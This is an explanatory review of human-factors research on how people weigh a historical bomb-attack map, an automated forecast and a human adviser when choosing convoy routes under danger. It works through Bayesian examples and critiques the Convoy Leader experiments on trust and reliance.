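# Trust in automated decision aids when the information conflicts and the danger is high

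## What trust, reliance and vulnerability mean

Research on trust in automation belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers look at when people follow a machine's advice, when they ignore it, and whether they are right to. Much of this research is about automated decision aids, which give an operator information, a forecast or a recommendation and leave the decision to the operator. That decision becomes hard when a second source contradicts the aid and a mistake could be fatal.

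Suppose a commander has to take a convoy across a hostile town tonight by one of two roads. A historical map of past bomb attacks shows seven on the north road since spring and one on the south road. An automated aid also supplies a projection, a forecast of where the next attack will come, which rates the south road as more dangerous tonight. A human adviser may agree with the map, the forecast or neither. The commander cannot test any of these sources before setting out, and if the one the commander follows is wrong, the people in the vehicles could be injured or killed. This exposure to harm is called vulnerability. Researchers disagree about whether vulnerability makes people rely on automation more or less, partly because they use the word "trust" for different things.

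### Two definitions of trust

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An agent can be a machine or a person, so the commander can trust the forecasting aid and the adviser in the same sense.

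An older definition, from the study of organisations, was written with managers and employees in mind. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

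Both definitions make vulnerability a condition of trust. Mayer and colleagues argue that people need trust only when something is at stake, and that being vulnerable implies having something important to lose. This is a problem for laboratory studies, because a volunteer who loses nothing by picking the wrong road may well follow an aid's advice, but trust probably has little to do with it.

Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people judge someone trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular area. It does not carry over to other areas, so an adviser who knows the town's politics may know little about where bombers bury explosives. Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting party good, apart from any personal gain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust.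 For example, a commander has reason to hesitate if an able and honest adviser cares more about keeping the north road open for supplies than about this convoy.

Benevolence and integrity fit a machine poorly, so Lee and See use three parallel grounds for trust from earlier work by Lee and Moray: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. An aid built to forecast attacks on foot patrols may have a good record of performance, but forecasting attacks on a convoy is outside its purpose. Lee and See add that trust tends to be sturdy when it rests on several of these grounds and can be volatile when it rests on only one. A commander who knows only that the aid has been right lately has little reason to keep trusting it after its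 first miss.

It is less clear whether anyone can trust a map at all. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain. The farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Meteorologists are not that party, since they supply data but have no control over the rain. On this strict view, the commander does not trust a historical map either, and uses it only to judge how dangerous each road is. Lee and See define trust more broadly, but their definition still requires an agent that acts on a person's behalf, which a static record of past attacks hardly does. This question affects how to interpret some of the best-known experiments. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust*, asked students in a convoy task to rate their trust in "the system", which was a map of past bomb attacks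 and insurgent areas.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Reliance means following a source. An observer can see reliance in a person's choices, but has to learn about trust from what the person reports. Lee and See place the two on a chain, borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. The "willingness" that Mayer and colleagues describe is closer to an intention, but they also distinguish it from behaviour, pointing out that a person who is willing to take a risk is not exposed to it until they act.

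A person who trusts an aid may still not follow it. Lee and See mention operators who have no time to engage the automation, or for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people follow an aid. For example, a commander under fire may trust the forecast but still take the nearest open street.

People also follow sources they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted coworker because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, so little risk remains. People also follow a distrusted source when they have no alternative. A commander who has standing orders to take the aid's route, or who has no map information or radio contact, will follow the aid even without trusting it.

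For this reason, Mayer and colleagues want researchers to measure trust with a survey and risk-taking by behaviour. Studies that use only questionnaires and studies that record only choices can find opposite effects of danger without either being wrong. Pearson and colleagues, who measured trust, raise this issue when they compare their results with an earlier convoy experiment by Lyons and Stokes, who measured reliance.

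People also differ in how ready they are to trust before the task begins. Mayer and colleagues expect this general readiness, called dispositional trust, to matter most when a person knows nothing yet about the particular source. Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can and cannot do, but say this needs more study.

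### Calibration, misuse, disuse and automation bias

The right amount of trust, called calibrated trust, matches how reliable the source is. Lee and See picture it as a diagonal line on a graph of the operator's trust against the aid's capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. If a forecast is right about nine times in ten, a commander who expects it to be right that often is on the line.

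Two further properties, resolution and specificity, describe how finely trust follows capability. Resolution is low when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, for example when a commander trusts an excellent aid and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The same aid may forecast well on main roads but badly in alleys, or well until its data feed fails. A commander with a single overall level of trust in it will then trust it too much in alleys and after the failure, even if that level is correct on average.

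Errors of reliance have their own names. Lee and See take two of them from Parasuraman and Riley:

- Misuse is relying on automation where it does not merit it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.
- Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

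Automation bias is narrower than misuse because it specifies a cause. The operator follows an aid's wrong advice, or misses something the aid fails to report, because they relied on the aid instead of checking for themselves. A commander shows automation bias by taking the road the forecast favours without looking at the open map, which shows an attack there that morning. It is not automation bias if the commander reads the map, weighs it and then follows a forecast that turns out wrong. A bad outcome alone does not prove misuse, because even perfectly calibrated reliance on a source that is right nine times in ten will end badly one time in ten.

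*Trusting Automation: Designing for Responsivity and Resilience*, a later review, argues that the emphasis on calibrating trust neglects both the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation and outcomes for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience. This objection is stronger for a unit that works with the same aid for a year than for a commander choosing a road on a single night.

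### Danger in the situation and danger in the source

"Risk" is as ambiguous a word as "trust". In *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) reviewed the theories and the available experiments and distinguished two kinds of perceived risk. Situational risk is how dangerous the situation is, for example because of bombs on the roads, darkness or thin armour. Relational risk is how likely a particular source is to fail the person who follows it. A quiet town with a very poor forecasting aid has low situational risk and high relational risk, while a town full of bombs with an excellent aid has the reverse.

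Mayer and colleagues had already made a similar distinction. In their model, perceived risk covers only gains and losses unrelated to the other party, and beliefs about the other party are part of trust.

In their review, Stuck and colleagues report a strong negative relationship between relational risk and trust. This is unsurprising, because thinking that an aid is likely to fail is close to not trusting it. For situational risk, they report that both its presence and the amount participants perceive affect reliance, which they call behavioural trust. They do not state in the abstract whether risk increases or decreases reliance, and they describe the research on risk and trust in automation as "limited".

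Operators may also fail to separate the two kinds of risk. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception and System Performance in Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes actual risk, the objective probability of failure, from perceived risk, which personal bias and past experience affect. High perceived risk can make people distrust a system that is objectively reliable, and users of automated cars often focus on fatal system errors even though these are rare. If commanders do the same, the forecast will seem worse to them when the town is more dangerous, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Experimenters who raise the danger in a scenario therefore cannot assume that they have changed only situational risk.

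### Three rival predictions

One prediction is that danger increases reliance on automation. Some researchers think people hold a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines make almost no errors. People with that expectation would have an obvious reason to follow the machine when an error could kill. Danger also tends to bring complexity and haste, and Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when people cannot fully understand what the automation is doing. However, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that earlier research supported the schema but more recent research has contradicted it. The argument also fits a forecasting aid much better than a map of past attacks. People who turn to such a map in danger may do so because they prefer evidence they can inspect attack by attack, and would perhaps do the same with a paper map.

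The opposite prediction is that danger increases reliance on people. Pearson and colleagues hypothesised that participants who perceived more risk would trust the human adviser more. They cite related research but do not spell out a mechanism. One possible mechanism follows from Mayer and colleagues' grounds of trust. A person can care whether the convoy arrives and can hold to principles, and both may matter more as the stakes rise. A human adviser can also answer questions, though not in a laboratory study where the adviser is a recording. But an adviser's motives are also a source of relational risk. A commander who suspects that the adviser has other priorities has more reason to worry about them when the danger is high.

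The remaining prediction is that danger makes people check more and rely less on any single source. It is based on Mayer and colleagues' threshold rule that a person acts on trust only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. If perceived risk rises while trust stays the same, the person at some point stops acting on trust alone. *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a George Mason University dissertation, tested the related idea that trust itself falls as risk rises and found mixed results.

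A simple calculation gives a second reason to expect more checking. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *L* the loss from following it when it is wrong, and *c* the loss from making a check that would expose the error. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Say the aid is wrong one time in twenty and a check takes 20 minutes. If a wrong road means an hour's detour, the expected loss is three minutes, so the check isn't worthwhile. If it means a wrecked vehicle, which the commander would wait 100 hours to avoid, the expected loss is five hours and the user should check, even though the aid is just as reliable. The rule can fail where danger also makes checking riskier, since a convoy that stops to consult its map is a target.

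The threshold rule concerns whether to take the risk at all, and the calculation assumes that a check is possible, so neither can be used to predict which source a person will follow when they must follow one. A commander who can wait, send a drone ahead or turn back can rely less on every source. But when a participant must click on either the road indicated by the map or the one recommended by the adviser, with no way to check, less reliance on one source will usually appear as more reliance on the other, even if danger has made the participant warier of both.

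## How a map of past attacks and a forecast should be weighed

To judge whether people rely on an aid too much or too little, researchers need to know the best choice given the same information. When two sources conflict, the standard is Bayes' rule, a rule of probability that shows how far new evidence should change an earlier estimate.

Suppose insurgents will attack exactly one of two roads today. The historical map shows 8 of the last 10 attacks on road A and 2 on road B, so it gives odds of 4 to 1 that today's attack will be on A. A commander who follows the map therefore takes B. The automated aid forecasts an attack on B, so following it means taking A instead.

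### Combining the two sources

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, write Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The commander starts with the map's odds of an attack on road A, which are 4 to 1, and multiplies them by how often the aid predicts B when the attack is coming on A, divided by how often it predicts B when the attack is coming on B. If the aid is right 85% of the time on either road, and its errors don't depend on the map, this ratio is 0.15/0.85. The odds of an attack on A fall to 0.71 to 1, a 41% chance, so the commander should take road A.

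Counting days gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such days, the attack is on A on 800, and the aid wrongly predicts B on 120 of those. The attack is on B on the other 200, and the aid correctly predicts B on 170. The aid therefore predicts B on 290 days, and on 120 of them (41%) the attack is on A.

A less reliable aid reverses the choice:

| How often the aid is right | Odds of an attack on A | Chance of an attack on A | Better road |
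|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 × 0.30/0.70 = 1.71 | 63% | B |
| 80% | 4 × 0.20/0.80 = 1 | 50% | Either |
| 85% | 4 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.71 | 41% | A |

The map and the aid deserve equal weight when the aid is right 80% of the time, because choosing by the map is also right 80% of the time. The same calculation applies if a human adviser replaces the aid, provided the commander knows how often the adviser is right.

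An aid that is right 85% of the time overall is much less reliable when it contradicts the map. On the 290 days when its answer is "B", it is right only 59% of the time, compared with 96% on the days when it agrees with the map. A commander with calibrated trust in the aid would therefore expect it to be wrong fairly often on the days when the choice is hard.

People tend to get this kind of problem wrong. Tversky and Kahneman describe a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. The chance that it was Blue is 41%, but people typically answer 80%, the witness's reliability. A commander who made the same mistake with an aid that is right 70% of the time would put the chance of an attack on B at 70% and take A, although the chance of an attack on A is 63%.

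People may give more weight to a map of past attacks than to a count of cabs. In Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem, the median answer fell to 60% when participants read that Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents, rather than that they made up 85% of the fleet. Tversky and Kahneman argued that an accident rate suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers, and that people use background figures more when they can see a cause in them. A cluster of attacks on one road also suggests a cause, such as good cover for the bombers.

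### Judging reliance by the disagreements

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this kind of calculation to score people's choices. They count reliance only when the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own judgment, because when the two agree, the choice doesn't show which one the person followed. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses Bayes' rule.

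The map can take the place of the human's recommendation. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time when its data feed works and 75% of the time when the feed is failing, and each happens on half the days. If the map is right 80% of the time, the best policy is to follow the aid when the feed works and the map when it is failing. This policy finds the safe road 87.5% of the time, compared with 85% for always following the aid. A commander who uses it sides with the aid in only about 40% of the cases where the aid and the map disagree.

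Someone who sides with the aid in 40% of disagreements can still do badly by picking the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss and separate it from reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely overall. The two losses need different remedies. A commander who cannot tell on which days the aid is reliable needs a warning light on the data feed more than instruction about trusting the aid. Guo and colleagues measure both losses by the consequences of each mistake. When the aid is right 80% of the time, the two roads are equally good, so neither choice counts as an error.

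### When a larger loss changes the choice

The size of the loss from an attack doesn't affect which road is better, as long as it would be the same on both. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is on A. The expected loss is *p* × loss for taking A and (1 − *p*) × loss for taking B. If *p* is 41%, a loss of 20 gives expected losses of about 8 on A and 12 on B, and a loss of 100 gives 41 and 59. A is better in both cases, and would be for any loss, because multiplying both chances by the same positive number doesn't change which is smaller.

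If an experimenter increases the convoy's vulnerability equally on both roads, and the participant must still pick one, the better road stays the same. The larger loss alone is therefore no reason to switch between the map and the forecast. Participants who switch may have an understandable reason, but only if they believe the danger also changed how reliable the sources were.

Vulnerability matters when an attack would cause greater losses on one road than on the other. Road A might run between high walls, where a single bomb would trap every vehicle behind it. If the risk of an attack on A is 41%, the commander should switch to B once the losses from an attack on A would be more than about 1.4 times those from an attack on B, even though an attack is more likely on B.

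How much harm an attack would do also matters when the commander has another option. Suppose the convoy can avoid an attack by waiting until tomorrow, at a loss of 10. If an attack would cause a loss of 20, taking A has an expected loss of about 8, so the convoy should go. If an attack would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is 41 and the convoy should wait. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss from an attack exceeds about 24. This threshold assumes that the loss from waiting stays at 10. If the supplies are for a besieged outpost and waiting also becomes five times as harmful, the convoy should go even when an attack would cause a loss of 100.

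### Why 16 against 8 is stronger than 2 against 1

The example assumed the map's 8 out of 10 was reliable, but a short record can mislead. *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence* (Kvam and Pleskac, 2014) distinguishes the strength of evidence, the proportion of a sample that favors one option, from its weight, the size of the sample. A map with 16 attacks on A and 8 on B has the same strength as one with 2 on A and 1 on B, but far more weight.

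If the two roads were equally dangerous, chance alone would put at least 2 of 3 attacks on A half the time, but at least 16 of 24 there only about 8% of the time. A commander who sees the smaller record should therefore stay closer to even odds. One standard way is to assume, before seeing the record, that every split between the roads is equally plausible, which amounts to adding one imaginary attack to each road's count. The chance that the next attack is on A is then 60% for the record of 2 against 1 and 65% for 16 against 8.

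By the same method, 8 against 2 gives odds of 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so the aid needs to be right only 75% of the time to balance the map. The choice stays the same for aids that are right 70% or 85% of the time, but it reverses for an aid that is right 78% of the time.

A long record of attacks can still mislead if it leaves out how often convoys used each road. A road with eight attacks in 400 crossings is safer than one with two attacks in 20. Attack records often lack these crossing counts. Singpurwalla (2011), in *Network routing in a dynamic environment*, notes that attacks in Iraq tended to become public through press reports, while the numbers of convoy crossings and bombs cleared stayed classified.

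### Forecasts that draw on the same records

Multiplying the map's odds by the aid's ratio is correct only if the forecast adds information that the map does not contain. Many forecasting aids learn from past attacks. If an aid only counts the same ten attacks and names the road attacked more often, its forecast of A adds no information, and the chance of an attack on A stays at 80%. A commander who treated the map and the forecast as independent would wrongly put the chance at 96%.

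Double counting can also send the convoy down the wrong road. Suppose the aid has already combined the map with fresh intelligence, and reports a 59% chance of an attack on B. The commander should accept that figure and take A. If the commander applies the map's 4 to 1 odds of an attack on A again, the estimated chance of an attack on A rises to 74% and B looks better. It is still worth checking the map for attacks the aid may have missed, such as one this morning, but the commander shouldn't count the old attacks twice. The same caution applies to advice from a person who has already studied the map.

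Often nobody knows exactly how much the sources overlap. The most direct remedy is to count how often the aid was right on past days when it and the map disagreed. That figure already reflects any overlap, so it needs no further adjustment for the map. However, there may be few such days.

### Adversaries who change their habits

Attackers can see the same pattern of past attacks that the map shows. If convoys avoid A because of its history, insurgents have a reason to move to B. Suppose there is an even chance that they have abandoned their old habits, in which case the map does not help predict today's attack. The chance of an attack on A, before considering the aid's forecast, then falls from 80% to 65%. An aid that is right 70% of the time now outweighs the map, which it did not do at 80%. But an aid that learned from the old attacks may also be out of date, so its past accuracy may not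 hold.

Feron (2014) uses game theory to model a convoy that travels repeatedly between the same two places and an ambusher who responds to its choices. The convoy chooses routes to keep expected casualties low, and the ambusher tries to make them as high as possible. In the simplest version, with two roads and equal losses, the convoy should choose at random and take each road half the time, since the ambusher could exploit any preference. If an attack on one road would do twice the damage, the convoy should take that road a third of the time. These proportions stay the same if the damage on both roads doubles.

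Real insurgents may not be perfect strategists, so the commander may do better to learn how a particular opponent thinks. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a commander who moves through a grid of 36 intersections, where supporting troops brings a benefit and each road has a cost. The insurgent leader can send reinforcements to one neighbouring intersection at a time, which cuts the benefit there by 30%. A simple opponent reinforces the intersection that is best for the commander. A more cunning one expects the commander to avoid that intersection and reinforces the second best.

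The commander starts with no strong view about which opponent she faces. At each intersection she compares the benefit she finds with the one she expected. A shortfall at the best intersection makes the simple opponent more likely, while one at the second best suggests the cunning opponent. If her initial estimates of the benefits are poor, she learns slowly, because she cannot tell interference from her own mistake. Banks and colleagues also prove, under a mild condition, that choosing the route step by step does at least as well on average as fixing it in advance. Their model has only two types of opponent, though, and assumes that the commander knows how much damage interference does. *Network routing for insurgency* (Wang and Banks, 2011) had earlier applied a related method to convoys with imperfect intelligence about where the bombs were.

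### A method for updating route probabilities

Singpurwalla's paper shows how a planner could combine several kinds of evidence without modelling the opponent's moves. It estimates the chance of a bomb on each link of a road network from part of Iraq, with three possible routes between the start and the destination. The estimate for a link combines three things:

- the link's own history, meaning whether each past crossing met a bomb
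- the record for the rest of the region, together with features of each place such as its distance from a mosque or a bus station
- the planner's own prior opinion

The calculation averages every possible underlying rate of bombs on the link, weighting each rate by how well it fits all three. Singpurwalla leaves the link's own history out of the regional record "to avoid any duplicate weighting of data", which is the same overlap problem. An aid's forecast could be added as a fourth weight, but only if it were based on information the other three don't use.

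Singpurwalla's treatment of quiet periods is more unusual. Ordinarily, each crossing without a bomb lowers the estimated risk, and the calculation raises the chance of a safe crossing to the power of *n* after *n* quiet crossings. Singpurwalla argues that insurgents may let convoys pass to create a false sense of security, so he uses the *n*th root of *n* as the power instead. Four quiet crossings then count as about 1.4, and a hundred count as barely more than one. Starting with no opinion and using only the link's own history, the ordinary method gives a risk of about 1% after a hundred quiet crossings, while his gives about 33%. If there is a bomb on the hundredth crossing after 99 quiet ones, the estimates are 2% and 49%.

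This guards against complacency, but it means that a road insurgents have no interest in can never have a good record. A planner who uses the method may send convoys on long detours to avoid such a road. Singpurwalla based the formula on a judgement about how insurgents behave and did not derive it from data on them.

Singpurwalla applies the method to a bridge that convoys had crossed four times without meeting a bomb. Using regional records of 12 other bridges, four of which had been attacked, he calculates a 30.6% chance of a bomb on the next crossing. That precision is misleading, because the calculation uses 12 cases to estimate five quantities, and he calls one of his starting assumptions about them arbitrary. In *Discussion of "Network routing in a dynamic environment"* (2011), Thomas and Fienberg agree with him that the lack of data makes such methods hard to validate, especially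 where they involve an adversary. They also suggest a different way to use expert opinion. The planner would ask experts to estimate the risk on every road and use their answers to work out how much weight to give features such as distance from a mosque. An expert's hunch about one road would then affect the estimates for similar roads.

Singpurwalla lacks data on the other nine links, so to compare whole routes he scales their risks from the bridge's figure according to length and assumes that bombs on different links are independent. The three-link route over the bridge then has a 44.4% chance of avoiding every bomb, and a five-link route around it has a 48.0% chance. The five-link route is best if the loss from travelling each link is a hundredth of the loss from meeting a bomb, but the three-link route is best if it is a tenth. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a planner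 whose convoy became more vulnerable, while the losses in fuel and time stayed the same, would have good reason to take the longer route.

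## Convoy experiments with a map and a human adviser

Most people combine sources by judgment rather than by calculation, as a planner using Singpurwalla's method would. Psychologists have studied this using Convoy Leader, a computer task in which a historical map and a human adviser support different routes. Nearly all of this work comes from two groups, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and North Carolina State University. The Air Force group found that people followed the adviser less often when the danger was high. The North Carolina group found that people who perceived more danger trusted the adviser more. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns reliance and the second concerns trust.

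### How the task works

In these experiments, participants choose a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* describes the version that Pearson, Welk and colleagues used in 2016. A map shows three routes, the sites of past attacks with improvised explosive devices (home-made bombs) and the areas the enemy holds. One route has the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it, but the map doesn't label it as the best, so participants have to work that out themselves. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommends a different route, using information he obtained separately from the map. Neither the map nor the officer supports the third route.

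The Air Force group first planned to use the platform for a different purpose. In *Trust and Decision Making*, Lyons, Stokes and colleagues (2008) argued that research had concentrated on trust in automation and neglected how people who work far apart come to trust each other. They planned an experiment with three levels of vulnerability and four ways of presenting a local expert: video with little emotion, video with strong emotion, audio alone and text chat. Each participant would face all three levels of vulnerability but meet the expert in only one form. Participants would also see practical details of each route, such as the fuel it required. The group published the same plan in a journal a year later (Lyons, Stokes and colleagues, 2009, *Trust and decision-making*).

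In that plan, the expert's trustworthiness was in question, and the map supplied the facts of the situation. Later papers call the same kind of map an "automated tool" and study how far people trust it. Pearson and colleagues admit that it "was not true automation", because it had a clear answer but did not take over the task. That doesn't settle the question, since every automated decision aid leaves the decision to the operator. A bigger difficulty is that the map gives no recommendation or forecast. It is a record, which participants analyse themselves when they count the bomb sites and pick the road with the fewest.

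In these experiments, "reliance on automation" therefore mostly means taking the route that looks safest on a map of past attacks. The opposing source is a human adviser with separate intelligence. Neither the original plan nor the 2016 version includes a projection, so a preference for the map would not show that people prefer an aid's projection to a person's advice, or that they prefer records to projections.

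### Choices at three levels of danger

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011), 40 participants completed three scenarios, with low, moderate and high risk. In each, a "human aid" told them explicitly which route to take, and an automated map gave them information. Participants followed the human aid less often when the risk was higher. However, they reported no difference between their intentions to rely on the human aid and on the automation.

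Citing earlier findings that people see automated tools as more accurate than humans, Lyons and Stokes suggest that their participants moved towards the automation as the risk rose. But if there was a third route, as in the 2016 version, some participants may have stopped following the adviser without starting to follow the map. Suppose that at low risk 20 of the 40 participants take the adviser's route, 15 take the map's and 5 take the third. If the numbers at high risk are 12, 15 and 13, eight fewer participants follow the adviser but no more follow the map.

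Pearson and colleagues raise two other objections. One is that an experiment with 40 participants has limited statistical power, so it could easily miss a real effect. This matters more for the intentions, where the experiment found no difference, than for the choices, where it found one. The sample size still affects how to interpret the choices, because statistically significant effects in small samples tend to look larger than they are.

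Their other objection is that the adviser's recommendations may not have been consistent across scenarios. Each participant met the adviser three times. If his advice in the second scenario seemed to contradict his advice in the first, participants had a reason to discount him in the third, whatever the danger. If the high-risk scenario also tended to come last, this loss of confidence would look like an effect of danger. Varying the order would spread the problem evenly over the three levels of risk, but it would not help if his advice was least convincing in the high-risk scenario.

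### Adding attacks also changes the evidence

A more basic problem, which Pearson and colleagues do not mention, is how the experimenters made the scenarios more dangerous. Lyons and colleagues planned to change how many bombs there had been and where the enemy forces were. The map displays both, so raising the danger this way also changes the evidence from one of the two conflicting sources. Lyons and Stokes describe their scenarios as differing in the potential for attack on the routes, which suggests that they used the same method.

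Even a participant who weighs the sources perfectly might then choose differently at high risk. Suppose the next attack will come on either the map's route or the adviser's, and the adviser picks the safe route 70% of the time. The table starts with one past attack on the map's route and three on the adviser's, then adds attacks in two ways. As before, it adds one imaginary attack to each count to allow for short records.

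| Scenario | Past attacks on the map's route | Past attacks on the adviser's route | Chance the next attack is on the adviser's route, from the map alone | The same chance after hearing the adviser | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 1 | 3 | 67% | 46% | Adviser's |
| High danger, four times as many attacks on each | 4 | 12 | 72% | 53% | Map's |
| High danger, nine more attacks on each | 10 | 12 | 54% | 34% | Adviser's |

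When the attacks on each route quadruple, the participant should switch from the adviser to the map. Reliance on the adviser would then fall even though fear played no part and the participant's opinion of him had not changed. When each route instead gains nine attacks, the map becomes almost useless for telling the routes apart, and the participant has a stronger reason to follow the adviser. The fall in reliance that Lyons and Stokes found would be strong evidence that danger itself puts people off human advice if their maps changed in the second way, but it is roughly what good reasoning would produce if they changed in the first. Moving the enemy zones could have either effect, depending on which route they ended up beside.

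This could also explain why choices changed while intentions did not. A participant who follows whichever source has the better evidence at the time can truthfully say they don't intend to rely on one more than the other. Other possible explanations include the small sample and people's limited knowledge of their own habits.

Experimenters could avoid the problem by keeping the map the same and changing how much harm an attack would do to the convoy, for example by replacing armoured vehicles with open trucks. If the extra harm were equal on every route, it would give participants no reason to switch routes. Experimenters could also add attacks in proportions that keep the strength of the evidence the same. By the method used in the table, a map with 5 attacks on one route and 11 on the other gives the same 67% as a map with 1 and 3, although it shows four times as many attacks.

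In real towns, commanders see danger and evidence change together, because more bombings put more marks on the map. Lyons and Stokes's result could therefore fairly describe how people behave as a town becomes more violent, even if it cannot show whether they are responding to the danger or to the better record.

### Perceived risk and trust in the officer

The North Carolina group did not vary the danger. Pearson and colleagues recruited 126 students with an average age of 19, most of them through political science courses, who took part online for course credit. Every student saw the same map and heard the same officer. Students received the two sources together in a third of the conditions, and received either the map or the officer first in the others. Each student chose a route only once, then filled in questionnaires about their trust in the officer and in the map, their workload and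 how risky they thought the situation was.

Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more. *Differences in Trust* reports a standardised coefficient of 0.20 for perceived risk. *In Automation We Trust*, the same group's other paper on the same data, also takes workload into account and reports 0.23. A coefficient of 0.20 means that a student whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher tended to score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on trust in the officer. By itself, perceived risk accounts for only about 4% of the differences in that trust. Dispositional trust had a much larger coefficient, 0.50, which is unsurprising because its questionnaire included statements such as "I believe in human goodness". Perceived risk was not related to trust in the map.

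Pearson and colleagues also found that students who saw more risk rated the officer higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, with coefficients of 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17. The link with benevolence was no stronger than the other two, which suggests that danger did not make people value the officer's concern for the convoy in particular. The students had only a 30-second video to go on, so they may have formed one general impression of him and answered all the questions accordingly.

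The correlation does not show that perceived risk caused the trust. The students rated the risk last, after hearing the officer, making their choice and answering the questions about trust. Those who believed the officer may have taken his warnings seriously and so seen the town as more dangerous. Some students may also have been more absorbed in the scenario, and so found both the danger and the officer more convincing. A general habit of giving high ratings is a less likely explanation, because it should have linked perceived risk to trust in the map as well.

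Workload was related to trust in the map instead. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less, with a coefficient of −0.23 in one paper and −0.25 in the other. The researchers had predicted this, although earlier studies had linked higher workload to more reliance on automation. They suggest that working out whether to trust the map took more effort than it seemed worth. This explanation is plausible because participants had to interpret the map, whereas the officer simply told them which road to take. It would apply less well to an aid that names a route. Distrust of the map could also have come first and made students work harder to decide.

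The workload measure, the NASA Task Load Index, was unreliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, a statistic used to check whether the questions in a scale measure the same thing, was 0.49. Researchers usually look for about 0.7 or higher, and the trust scales scored 0.87 to 0.90. Pearson and colleagues blame questions such as the one about physical effort, which makes little sense for a task done with a mouse.

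None of this appeared clearly in the routes the students chose. Slightly more of them followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither perceived risk nor workload predicted which route they took. However, a single choice from each of 126 people is a weak test. Even if nobody had taken the third route, a split of at least 75 to 51 would have been needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If 55% of all such students preferred the officer's route, an experiment of this size would find no significant difference more than four times in five.

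### Errors in the published figures

The two 2016 papers report the same averages under different labels. For example, a mean of 67.4 belongs to trust in the human in *Differences in Trust* and to workload in *In Automation We Trust*. The regression results show which labels are right. The raw and standardised coefficients linking dispositional trust to trust in the officer are almost equal (0.51 and 0.50), which is possible only if the two measures have nearly the same standard deviation. The only standard deviations that fit are 9.30 and 9.38. Working through the other coefficients in the same way gives these figures:

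| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional trust | 47.8 | 9.30 |
| Perceived risk | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| Workload | 3.1 | 1.07 |
| Trust in the officer | 67.4 | 9.38 |
| Trust in the map | 31.1 | 5.48 |

*Differences in Trust* therefore only swapped the means for perceived risk and dispositional trust, while *In Automation We Trust* has all five labels wrong. According to both papers, students rated the risk on a five-point scale, but the corrected figures show that this is also wrong, because ratings from 1 to 5 with a mean of 4.5 cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.3. The scale must have had more points, perhaps seven.

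*In Automation We Trust* also states that its model explains 23% of the differences in trust in the map. The F value beside it, 8.19, implies about 17%, which is close to the 16% in the other paper. The coefficients for workload and dispositional trust agree well between the two papers, so the errors do not affect the main findings. However, the average levels of risk and workload in *In Automation We Trust* need checking before use.

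### Can both results be true?

In *Differences in Trust*, Pearson and colleagues describe their finding as "directly in contrast to previous results", and write that Lyons and Stokes had found more trust in automation in riskier situations. But Lyons and Stokes's result was about reliance, and *In Automation We Trust* corrects the wording. Lyons and Stokes found that people followed the human adviser less at high risk. Pearson and colleagues found no significant relationship between perceived risk and people's choices, but their test was weak, so this result does not contradict the earlier one.

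The remaining difference is between less reliance on the adviser and more trust in him, and both findings could hold for the same group of people. Lyons and Stokes compared each person's choices at different levels of danger, while Pearson and colleagues compared different people who had seen the same scenario. For example, anxious participants might follow the adviser 80% of the time in a quiet town and 60% in a dangerous one, while calm participants follow him 50% and 30% of the time. Danger would then reduce reliance on the adviser by 20 percentage points in both groups, but in either town the people who felt most at risk would still follow him most.

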